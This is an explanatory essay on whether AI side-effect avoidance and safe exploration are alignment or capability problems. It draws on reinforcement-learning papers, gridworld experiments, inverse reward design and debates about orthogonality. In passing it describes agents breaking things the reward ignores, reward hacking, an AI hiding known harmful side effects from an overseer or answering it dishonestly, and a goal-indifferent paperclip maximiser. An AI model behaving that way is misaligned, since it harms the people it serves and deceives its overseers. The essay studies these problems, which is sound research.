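# Side-effect avoidance and safe exploration: alignment problems or capability problems?

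## The two problems and the two labels

Side-effect avoidance and safe exploration are two research problems in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Both concern damage that nobody asked for, caused by AI agents, which are systems that act in the world rather than only answer questions about it. A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not require, and it is negative if people would mind it. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn, without causing serious or irreversible harm.

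Researchers agree that side-effect avoidance and safe exploration are real problems, but disagree about whether each is an alignment problem or a capability problem. Alignment problems concern what an agent is trying to do, while capability problems concern how good it is at doing it and would go away if it were good enough.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

Most of the technical work on the two problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of its introduction to the field, describes the basic loop. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the state of the world and takes an action. The environment, meaning the world outside the agent, changes in response and may also change on its own. The agent then receives a reward, a number that scores how good or bad the current state is.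 The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

A reinforcement learner's policy is better the higher its return, which is the total reward over time rather than just the next reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth 0.86 at the start. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. An episode is a single run from a starting state to an end state, after which the agent begins afresh. One of Murphy's examples is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the chatbot and the user.

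The standard mathematical frame for these problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

If an agent knows all five parts, and the states and actions are few enough to list, it can compute the best policy in advance without trying anything out. Murphy points out that the agent usually does not know how the world will respond and has to learn a good policy from experience, which requires exploration.

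A designer also uses the reward function to specify the agent's objective, in the sense of what the agent is trained for. The objective a trained agent actually pursues can be different.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists side effects and safe exploration among five practical research problems related to accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, which is a negative side effect. It may also experiment with ways of mopping, which is fine in itself, but putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet would be unsafe exploration.

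A designer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. A designer who rewards only the task implicitly gives everything else in the room zero value, so an agent that maximises this reward will accept a major disruption in return for a tiny gain on the task. The designer meant something closer to "do this, within common-sense limits".

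Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the world already reflects people's preferences to some extent, and disturbing it tends to move it away from them. But they saw no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They treated avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, which is harder to specify.

They also considered the obvious objection that each bad objective is one designer's mistake, which that designer should fix. They answered that side effects are similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting, so a general remedy might carry over from one task to another.

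A different problem arises when an agent explores, meaning that it takes actions that don't look best on current information because it may learn from them. Two common methods are epsilon-greedy, which sometimes picks an action at random, and R-max, which assumes that anything the agent hasn't tried will bring a high reward. Neither checks for danger. This hardly matters in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is losing a life or some score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. Amodei and colleagues suspected that cleverer exploration could be even worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

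However, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that a little prior knowledge can often make exploration much safer. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, can use a book instead of a live tiger. Engineers can also hard-code an escape manoeuvre into a robot helicopter, which works well as long as they can foresee everything that might go wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts its five problems by where in the design process the mistake enters. Side effects fall under a wrong objective, together with reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In this group, maximising the written objective causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Safe exploration falls under the learning process, together with distributional shift, in which an agent meets conditions unlike those it trained in.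 Here the designer has written the right objective, and the agent would behave correctly if it had "perfect beliefs", but it acts on poor data or with too limited a model. Scalable oversight falls between these groups, because the designer can judge the agent's behaviour correctly but lacks the resources to do so often.

At the time, these problems were mostly a concern for the future. Olah (2016) announced the list on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and described the five problems as "minor issues today".

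### Boxes and islands

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) turned this kind of discussion into a set of small environments that a programmer could run. Each is a grid of at most ten cells by ten, on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent typically receives a reward of 50 for entering a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

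Every environment has two scoring functions. The agent receives the ordinary reward function but never sees the performance function, which scores what the designers really want, including safety. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem when the two functions differ, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. It is a robustness problem when the functions are the same, because the reward is right and the agent falls short of it.

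Side effects are a specification problem in this scheme. In the environment that tests for them, a box stands between the agent and the goal, and the agent moves the box by walking into it. The quick route pushes the box down, where the agent cannot get it back. A longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could still move it back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal and the number of steps taken. The performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

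Safe exploration is a robustness problem. Its test environment is an island with a robot that is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step, the robot receives a reading of its distance from the nearest water. Leike and colleagues wanted the robot to reach the goal while always keeping that reading above zero, even while it was still learning.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the day, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the box environment, both collected high reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. On the island, both learned to reach the goal, but each walked into the water more than 100 times while learning and made no use of the distance reading. These figures exclude the worst quarter of the training runs, so if anything they overstate how well the agents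 did. But the results are weak evidence of how hard the problems are because, as Leike and colleagues wrote, the algorithms were not designed to deal with side effects or safety constraints and should be expected to fail.

The island environment fits slightly awkwardly in its group because neither its reward function nor its performance function includes the requirement to be safe *during* learning. The two functions are identical, so an agent that ends training with a flawless route gets a perfect score for that route, however many times it entered the water while learning. The safety requirement is represented by the separate distance reading, and the experimenters had to plot the number of steps into the water on a separate graph.

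The specification problems also faced an obvious complaint, that it seems unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see. Leike and colleagues replied that they had done this on purpose, because real designers leave things out and the agents worth having would follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. They added that an agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, since a more robust agent collects more reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to repair the fault. They took this as a reason to give specification problems higher priority.

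The 2016 and 2017 papers both treat side effects as a problem with the objective and exploration as a problem with the learner, but they use different criteria. Amodei and colleagues asked where the design process had failed, while Leike and colleagues asked whether two functions coincide, which depends on what the environment's programmer chose to put into the visible reward. If the penalties of 5 and 10 were moved into that reward, the box environment would become a robustness problem, even though the box would still be in the same corner.

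The algorithms in both papers are now outdated, but researchers still use the environments, now with agents built on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) recasts several of them as office work. The box becomes a database migration in which the hidden danger is irreversibly replacing the schema, the plan by which the database organises its contents. The safe course is to make a backup, alter the schema in increments, verify the result and deploy it, which earns 46 on both the visible reward and the hidden score.

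*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. The agent reads the grid as rows of typed characters. In one episode it goes around the lava and reaches the goal in ten steps, for a reward of 40. In another, a clear case of incompetence, it loses count of the columns, concludes that it is below a gap, and moves up into the lava, for a reward of −55.

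### A robot, a door and a vase

The vase case gets easier to argue about once it has numbers in it. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a door and pays 1 for each step, with no discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and goes through a vase. The long route takes 6 steps and spares it. The returns are

- short route, vase broken: 10 − 4 = 6
- long route, vase intact: 10 − 6 = 4

The state in this Markov decision process records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole, but the reward has no term for the vase. The policy with the highest return breaks the vase, and it also breaks any replacement put out for the next episode. Its route earns 2 points more than the route that avoids the vase, so if the owner would give up more than 2 points to keep the vase, the reward ranks the routes in the wrong order.

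A small change turns this into a case of exploration. If the designer remembers the vase and takes off 5 points for breaking it, the short route returns 1 point and the long route still returns 4. A robot that had learned this would take the long route. But a newly built robot has not learned what happens when it drives into a vase. It tries the short route to find out, breaks the vase, collects 1 point, and takes the long route from then on.

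Someone who walked in after the first episode would find the same shards on the floor in both cases. The first robot has nothing left to learn and will do it again. The second did it because it had something to learn, and one vase was the price of the lesson. (One vase is cheap. If the lesson costs a helicopter, or a person, it is little comfort that the robot will know better next time.)

### Alignment, capability and the limit of competence

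As a working definition, an agent is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Capability, or competence, is how well an agent can achieve whatever objective it has, and it includes how much the agent knows. The agent that miscounted its columns lacked capability. An agent that saw the lava clearly and pushed a bystander into it to save a step would have an alignment problem.

Researchers distinguish alignment problems from capability problems in different ways. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, defines alignment narrowly: an agent is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it does so badly. Others define it broadly, by whether the system's behaviour turns out to be what people wanted. Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme has a separate category, mistakes, for harm that an AI causes without knowing that the developer did not intend it.

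The limit of competence is a thought experiment often used to separate capability problems from alignment problems. We imagine making the agent arbitrarily capable without changing its objective, and ask which of its problems remain. Any that disappear were capability problems, while the rest are candidates for alignment problems. Nobody disputes that miscounting columns would disappear. The 2016 phrases about perfect learning and perfect beliefs are similar to this test, but Amodei and colleagues used them to sort the origins of accidents and did not label the results as alignment or capability problems.

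Applying the test to the vase requires two decisions. The first is whether the objective held fixed is the reward as the designer wrote it or doing what the owner wants. Only a robot with the latter objective would use the fact that the owner likes the vase. The second decision is what "arbitrarily capable" includes. It could mean that the robot already knows everything about the room and never has to explore, or that it is as good as possible at finding things out but still has to explore.

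The dispute is over whether a robot, however competent, would still break the vase to save two steps, and whether it would still break one to learn what happens.

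## The view that both are failures of knowledge or skill

Some researchers argue that a competent robot that is trying to do what its owner wants would avoid both harmful side effects and unsafe exploration. If such a robot breaks a vase, it didn't notice the vase, didn't realise that its owner liked it, or steered badly. Its motives are fine, but it needs better knowledge or steering.

### The well-meaning assistant

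This view rests on the narrow definition of alignment that Paul Christiano set out in 2018. Under it, whether an AI is aligned depends only on whether it is trying to do what its operator wants. Researchers often call this intent alignment.

Christiano's model of alignment is a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what their employer wants. He lists ways such an assistant can still do damage, and two of them concern side effects. The assistant may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or may foresee the effect but know too little about the employer's preferences to see that it is bad. For example, an assistant who puts a hot pan on an old table may not know that heat marks varnish, or may know it but wrongly think that nobody cares about the table. Christiano holds that learning more about varnish, or about the employer, would make the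 assistant better but no more aligned.

A lot depends on how one reads "what the operator wants". In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. In one sense, the assistant is trying to do something the operator doesn't want. But Christiano counts it as aligned, because it is trying to do what it thinks the operator wants. On this reading, which philosophers call de dicto, the assistant's goal is "whatever the operator wants", and it can be wrong about what that is.

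This definition applies directly to side effects. An agent that is trying to do what people want has a reason to avoid anything it expects them to mind, and it will accept some damage only if it expects them to think the task is worth it. So if it does damage they would have refused, it either didn't foresee the damage, misjudged how much they would mind, or couldn't carry out the plan that avoided it. The first two are gaps in knowledge, and the last is a lack of skill.

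Much the same argument applies to exploration. An agent of this kind treats any harm an experiment might do as bad for the people it works for. If it knows roughly what happens when a wet mop touches an electrical outlet, it has no reason to try it. The view is harder to apply to an agent that knows an experiment is risky, has no safer way to learn, and goes ahead on people's behalf. A defender of the view can still attribute the resulting harm to missing knowledge, since an agent that already had the answer would not have needed the experiment.

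### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, saw Christiano's definition as a new way to divide up the work of building AI systems that do what we want. The older way is to define the behaviour we want and then work out how to get it. The new way is to build a system that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

The two divisions classify side effects differently. The older one matches the specification and robustness problems of the DeepMind gridworlds. A reward with no term for the vase is a bad definition of the desired behaviour, while a robot that walks into the water while learning has failed to obtain the defined behaviour. Under Shah's alternative, both problems can count as failures of competence. A robot that is trying to do what its owner wants will not treat a gap in the written reward as permission, and it has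 its own reason to stay out of the water.

Shah liked this division because it puts the main urgent difficulty into one part of the problem. A system that tries to do what we want can make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allowed for one exception that is also on Christiano's list, a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor. (Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, objected that the division moves problems he considers urgent into the half that sounds less urgent.)

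*AI Alignment Landscape*, a commentary on a similar breakdown of the field, offers another argument for this view. Its author hopes that well-motivated systems will check with people before taking unusual irreversible actions, which would make robustness and reliability less important. An agent could then be ignorant of many possible harms and still be fairly safe, as long as it recognised when to ask.

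Dai doubted that an agent could easily tell which actions are irreversible. Nobody can undo all the consequences of any action, so calling an action "reversible" has to mean that its effect on what people value can be undone. To judge that, an agent already needs some idea of what people value. Dai thought that a rule against irreversible high-impact actions would work only for an agent with a small amount of uncertainty about values. A robot that had no idea why people keep vases might count breaking one as reversible, since all the material is still there.

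### DeepMind's category of mistakes

A large AI company now uses a related distinction in its safety planning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (Shah, the lead author, is the same Rohin Shah.)

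They sort the risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately gets the AI to cause. Structural risks come from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The other two areas cover harm that comes from the AI itself, which is misalignment if the AI "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent and a mistake if it does so unknowingly. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut by overloading the line and burning it out.

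Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. In a footnote, they extend it to "instinctive" biases and to cases where training has taught the AI to believe that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. Under their fuller definition, the harm is misalignment if the reason for it is present in the AI system or its training process, even if the AI cannot put that reason into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small model that reads information off the AI's internal activity, to detect it. The harm is a mistake if the reason lies only in surroundings that the AI had no access to, as when the AI tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and the AI has no way of knowing.

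This broad definition limits how far the DeepMind scheme supports the view that side effects are failures of knowledge. Shah and colleagues list a wrong reward function among the reasons that make harm a case of misalignment. So a robot that breaks vases because its designer trained it on a reward with no term for them counts as misaligned, even if nothing in it represents the owner's feelings about vases. They also discuss side effects directly. If an AI knows that a plan it proposes has harmful side effects, an overseer can ask about them, and the AI can answer honestly or hide them. But if it designs a new compound with destructive properties it knew nothing about, the harm would generally count as a mistake, and asking the AI would not have helped.

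Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the scope of their plan for several reasons. Because mistakes involve no adversary, they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though Shah and colleagues concede this is partly because "severe" is a high bar. They expect existing defences against attackers to stop accidents too. They also note that many people are already working to make AI more capable. They think severe mistakes are most plausible in research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger, and in military uses, where competition might push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes.

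They count harm as severe only if an incident significantly harms humanity. A smashed vase or a local power cut falls well below that threshold, so their decision to set mistakes aside is no evidence that ordinary mistakes will be rare or do little damage.

They name four remedies. The first is better capabilities, because mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, though even a very capable agent needs to be told relevant facts it doesn't know. The second is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, as the leaders of the United States and China did when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The third is a shield, a system that checks each action before the AI carries it out, which engineers have used with an AI that cools data centres. The fourth is to deploy in stages, from low stakes to high, as developers of self-driving cars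 do. Only the first remedy improves the agent, while the others limit the harm its mistakes can do.

Relying too heavily on the boundaries between the areas would be a mistake. Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the areas do not form a clean categorisation and are mainly useful for organising the remedies.

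### Treating the reward as evidence

If side effects come from missing knowledge of what people want, an agent needs a source of that knowledge. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent could get some of it from the reward function, by treating what the designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted.

In their example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, avoiding grass where it can. She has only grass and dirt in mind, and the reward she writes works well for both. Then the robot meets lava, to which her reward assigns an arbitrary value, and it may drive straight in. A robot that takes the reward literally cannot tell that Alice would never have wanted this.

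The formal version scores a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). The robot cannot see Alice's true weights, w*. It knows the weights she wrote down, w̃, and the training world she wrote them for, M̃.

The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a given reward the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true standards, in the training world:

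P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of a robot that follows w̃ in the training world, and β for how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she picks at random. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from what she wrote to what she might have meant:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is what the robot believed beforehand. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that the robot judges her choice against the alternatives. Computing Z exactly requires solving a planning problem for every alternative, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. One method samples only some of the alternatives. Another has the robot infer Alice's reward as if she had given it β demonstrations of good behaviour with features φ̃.

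The formula shows why the robot should be unsure about lava. The training world has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, and seeing that her reward omits lava doesn't change the robot's belief about that weight.

The same formula applies to the vase, where the short route returned 6 points and the detour 4. Suppose that before seeing the reward, the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the owner minding a broken vase, in which case breaking it loses 10 points. Suppose also that the designer shares the owner's tastes and can write only two rewards, one with a vase penalty large enough to make the robot take the detour and one with no vase penalty. She writes the one with no penalty.

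- If she tested the robot in a room with no vase, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, and the probability stays at 0.3.
- If she tested it in a room with the vase and β is 1, leaving out the penalty would have been a very odd choice for someone who minded. The probability falls to about 0.0002.
- If she tested it in the same room but was a poor designer, with β at 0.1, it falls only to about 0.19.

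So the same missing term can mean very different things, depending on what the designer could see and how careful she was. A robot that is wrong about either will draw the wrong conclusion about the vase, even if it calculates correctly.

The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. If it maximises the expected reward, it behaves as if the average of its possible weights were certainly correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route whose worst score across the sample was highest. This worked considerably better when the robot took the worst case separately at each step than when it took one worst case for the whole route.

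They tested this in Lavaland, a grid whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps included 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. The method helped less when Alice defined her reward on the output of a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier can label lava as the target, and the robot then reasons from the wrong label.

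The method makes a robot wary of anything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids unexpected lava this way will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they thought asking the designer would be key to solving this. Their model also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can represent. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes part of this assumption by allowing any set of possible true rewards over which the robot can do approximate Bayesian inference. A harder problem is that real designers make systematic errors. The 2017 model of Alice leaves these out, and the experiments simulated Alice instead of testing human designers.

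### Inferring preferences from the room

A robot could also learn about people's preferences from the room it arrives in. If people have lived around a vase for years and it is still intact, they probably took some care not to break it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

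The robot sees only s₀, the state of the room when it starts work. It assumes Alice has been acting in the room for T steps and has a reward θ·f(s), where f(s) lists features of the state, such as the number of broken vases. It also assumes she is roughly rational, meaning that she nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

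For any candidate θ, the robot can then work out how likely Alice was to leave the room as it is, by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

It looks for the θ that makes this probability high, starting from a guess and adjusting it step by step. At each step it simulates the possible pasts, works out how θ would have to change to make each of them more likely, and gives more weight to the pasts that fit best with the room and the current guess. The result, θ_Alice, goes into a final reward together with the reward that Alice specified for the task:

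θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

The number λ sets how much weight the specified task gets. The two parts can conflict, because θ_Alice usually rewards leaving things as they are and a task usually requires some change.

Shah and colleagues compared this with three other approaches in small gridworlds. One robot followed the specified reward literally. The other two had an impact penalty, a deduction for changing the world. One lost reward for any difference from the starting state's features, and the other for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

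| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train that the robot could break | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no reward specified | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward includes this | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
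| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits this | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never had reason to go near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to keep it in place, because the train's movement counted as a change. In the battery tests, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, although Alice wanted the train to run. The robot that inferred her preferences concluded that she was happy to use batteries on the train, because one battery had already been used and the train was running.

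The most instructive failure is in the last row of the table. Alice's route never took her near this vase, so she would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and drove through it. Oddly, it avoided the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered pasts in which the vase had been in her way.

These experiments show that the inference can work under favorable conditions. The robot had an exact model of its world, and the researchers had chosen the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed both conditions. Its system learns the features and learns to simulate human actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the system reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled from an agent that had already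 mastered it.

Some preferences also can't be discovered by looking at the room, however closely. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. We want the atmosphere to contain it, but nobody deliberately put it there, so their method would not infer that we want it. They thought this mattered little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

### When to ask

The robot could also ask its operator. Christiano expects an aligned AI to try to clarify what its operator wants, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The vase example is simple enough to work through this weighing in full.

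Let p be the probability that the owner would mind losing the vase, with the loss again set at 10 points. The short route is worth 6 − 10p on average and the detour is worth 4, so the short route is better than the detour only if p is below 0.2. Now let the robot ask first, at a price of 0.5 points for the bother. If the owner doesn't mind, it takes the short route, and otherwise it takes the detour. With p at 0.3, the options are worth

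- short route: 6 − 10 × 0.3 = 3
- detour: 4
- asking first: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.9

Asking is the best option, and would remain so with any penalty for asking below 1.4 points. That figure is the value of information, meaning how much the robot expects the answer to improve its score. With a penalty of 0.5 points, asking is best for any p between about 0.06 and 0.75. Outside that range the robot is confident enough to act without asking, going through the vase if p is lower and taking the detour if p is higher.

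The condition of the room can move p from one range to another. Suppose that an owner who didn't care about the vase would break it on half of their walks through the room, and an owner who did care would never break it. After one walk that leaves the vase intact, p rises from 0.3 to 0.46, and asking is still best. After three such walks, p is 0.77, and the robot takes the detour without asking.

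Asking a question is also a way to explore, provided somebody knows the answer. This question lowers the score by half a point and breaks nothing. A new robot that doesn't know whether vases survive a collision can also ask its owner.

The calculation can still go wrong when the robot is trying to do what its owner wants. Suppose it puts p at 0.05 when the owner in fact loves the vase. It will decide that the question is not worth asking and drive through the vase, and the owner will lose 10 points. The robot was aligned the whole time by Christiano's definition, but it had a bad estimate, and it will not repeat the mistake once the owner has complained.

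### An agent that already wants to help

One objection is that this view assumes the agent has the right motive. Christiano's assistant is already trying to do what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell's robot plans using its beliefs about Alice's true reward because its programmers designed it to. The robot that asks about the vase counts the owner's loss as its own.

Knowing what people want doesn't change how an agent behaves unless it uses that knowledge to choose its actions. A robot could compute the same probabilities about Alice's attitude to lava and still maximise the reward as she wrote it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent like this. The designer's true reward is a random variable that the agent doesn't know, much as in inverse reward design, but the agent optimises a proxy, an approximation of the true reward. If someone told this agent the true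 reward without changing its objective, it would go on maximising the proxy.

It is also unclear how to give an agent the right motive. Christiano conceded that his definition is imprecise, partly because nobody has settled what it means for an AI system to have a motive. He warned against assuming that an AI's motive matches its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but humans mostly want other things. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe a similar gap, in which an AI learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but produces bad results in new situations. *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* divides controlling an AI's motives into four steps and argues that each of the first three involves deep challenges that will take significant scientific progress to overcome.

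Defenders of the knowledge view can accept all this, because they claim only that once an agent is trying to help, side effects and unsafe exploration add no further problem with its motives. But a robot whose only goal is to reach the door would still take the short route even if it learned everything about the owner's fondness for the vase, because that route scores 2 points more.

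## The view that side effects belong to alignment and exploration to capability

Cases like this lead some researchers to count side effects as an alignment problem, because becoming more competent doesn't give an agent a reason to care about them. They count unsafe exploration as a capability problem, because an agent already has its own reason to explore safely and only needs the competence to do it. The clearest statement of this view is a short exchange of comments from 2021.

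### Shlegeris's list

In *The alignment problem in different capability regimes*, a blog post on how the problem changes as systems become more capable, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that anyone trying to align a wildly superintelligent system need not worry about harm from incompetence. The system would still make some mistakes, but it would be very good at judging how much it knew, including at recognising when it didn't understand something about human values. (Rohin Shah summarised the post in September 2021 in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #165*.)

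He then listed problems that people sometimes call alignment problems but that disappear in the limit of competence. The list originally included both safe exploration and avoiding negative side effects.

Alex Turner, who had worked on methods for limiting side effects, objected to including them on the list. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent system could probably tell when it was having negative side effects, but saw no reason to conclude that it would avoid them. His example was a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may realise that people regard their own extinction as a negative side effect, but, in Turner's words, "This consideration does not move it." He thought exploration was different, because an agent that realises its way of exploring is unsafe has its own reason to find a better one.

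Shlegeris replied that Turner was basically right, and he removed side effects from the list but kept safe exploration on it.

With the unstated steps added, Turner's argument about side effects runs:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent can work out which effects of its actions people would mind.
2. It chooses its actions by how well they serve its own objective.
3. That objective may give no weight to what people mind.
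4. So making the agent more intelligent does not, by itself, make it avoid negative side effects.

His argument about exploration runs:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent can work out that a way of exploring is unsafe.
2. Exploring unsafely serves its own objective less well than exploring safely.
3. So it has a reason to look for a safer way, and becoming more intelligent makes it better at finding one.

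Turner also pointed out that an agent may have a concept of "negative side effect" that its designers cannot access. They could try asking it, but Shlegeris had already warned that it might be hard to get a superintelligent system to answer honestly. Another commenter suspected that a system would already have to be aligned to answer questions about human values the way we want.

### A better planner breaks the vase

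Greater competence can make side effects worse, as in the vase example. When the reward leaves out the vase, a weak planner that finds only the long route, worth 4 points, leaves the vase intact. A better planner also finds the short route, worth 6 points, and breaks the vase by taking it.

Suppose the robot's planning improves gradually, so that it finds the short route on a growing fraction q of its trips. Its average return is then 4 + 2q, and it breaks an average of q vases per trip. Each extra point of average return therefore means half a vase more broken per trip.

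Competence doesn't always add to the damage. A clumsy robot might clip the vase even on the long route, and better steering would prevent that. Whether competence helps also depends on how the reward ranks the routes. If the designer had included the 5-point penalty for breaking the vase, the better planner would choose the long route. If there were another four-step route that avoided the vase, the reward would rank the two short routes equally, and the planner might choose either one.

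The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter Podcast covers a real case of this pattern, though it concerns false answers, not side effects. Language models first learn to predict text from the internet, which contains many false claims. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions designed to draw out such falsehoods. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on these questions, but better on ordinary trivia with a similar structure. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. These models are long out of date, and Shah thought at the time that better prompts might fix the problem easily. But it makes sense that a model trained to predict what people write would get better at repeating their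 mistakes.

### The orthogonality thesis

Turner's argument about side effects rests on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which is a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

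The basic reason to believe the thesis is that an agent can search for good plans in the service of any goal. Bostrom also draws support from David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A robot may believe that the owner loves this vase, but if it wants only to reach the door, it has no desire that would make it act on that belief.

But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, such as by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

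The thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent any goal we chose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argued for a narrower version, partly by showing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

### Could a clever agent think better of its goal?

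Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, their term for skill at reaching a given goal. They doubt it holds for general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligent agent from doing the same. They were criticising the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but their question also applies to the vase, since a generally intelligent robot could wonder whether saving two steps is worth destroying something its owner loves.

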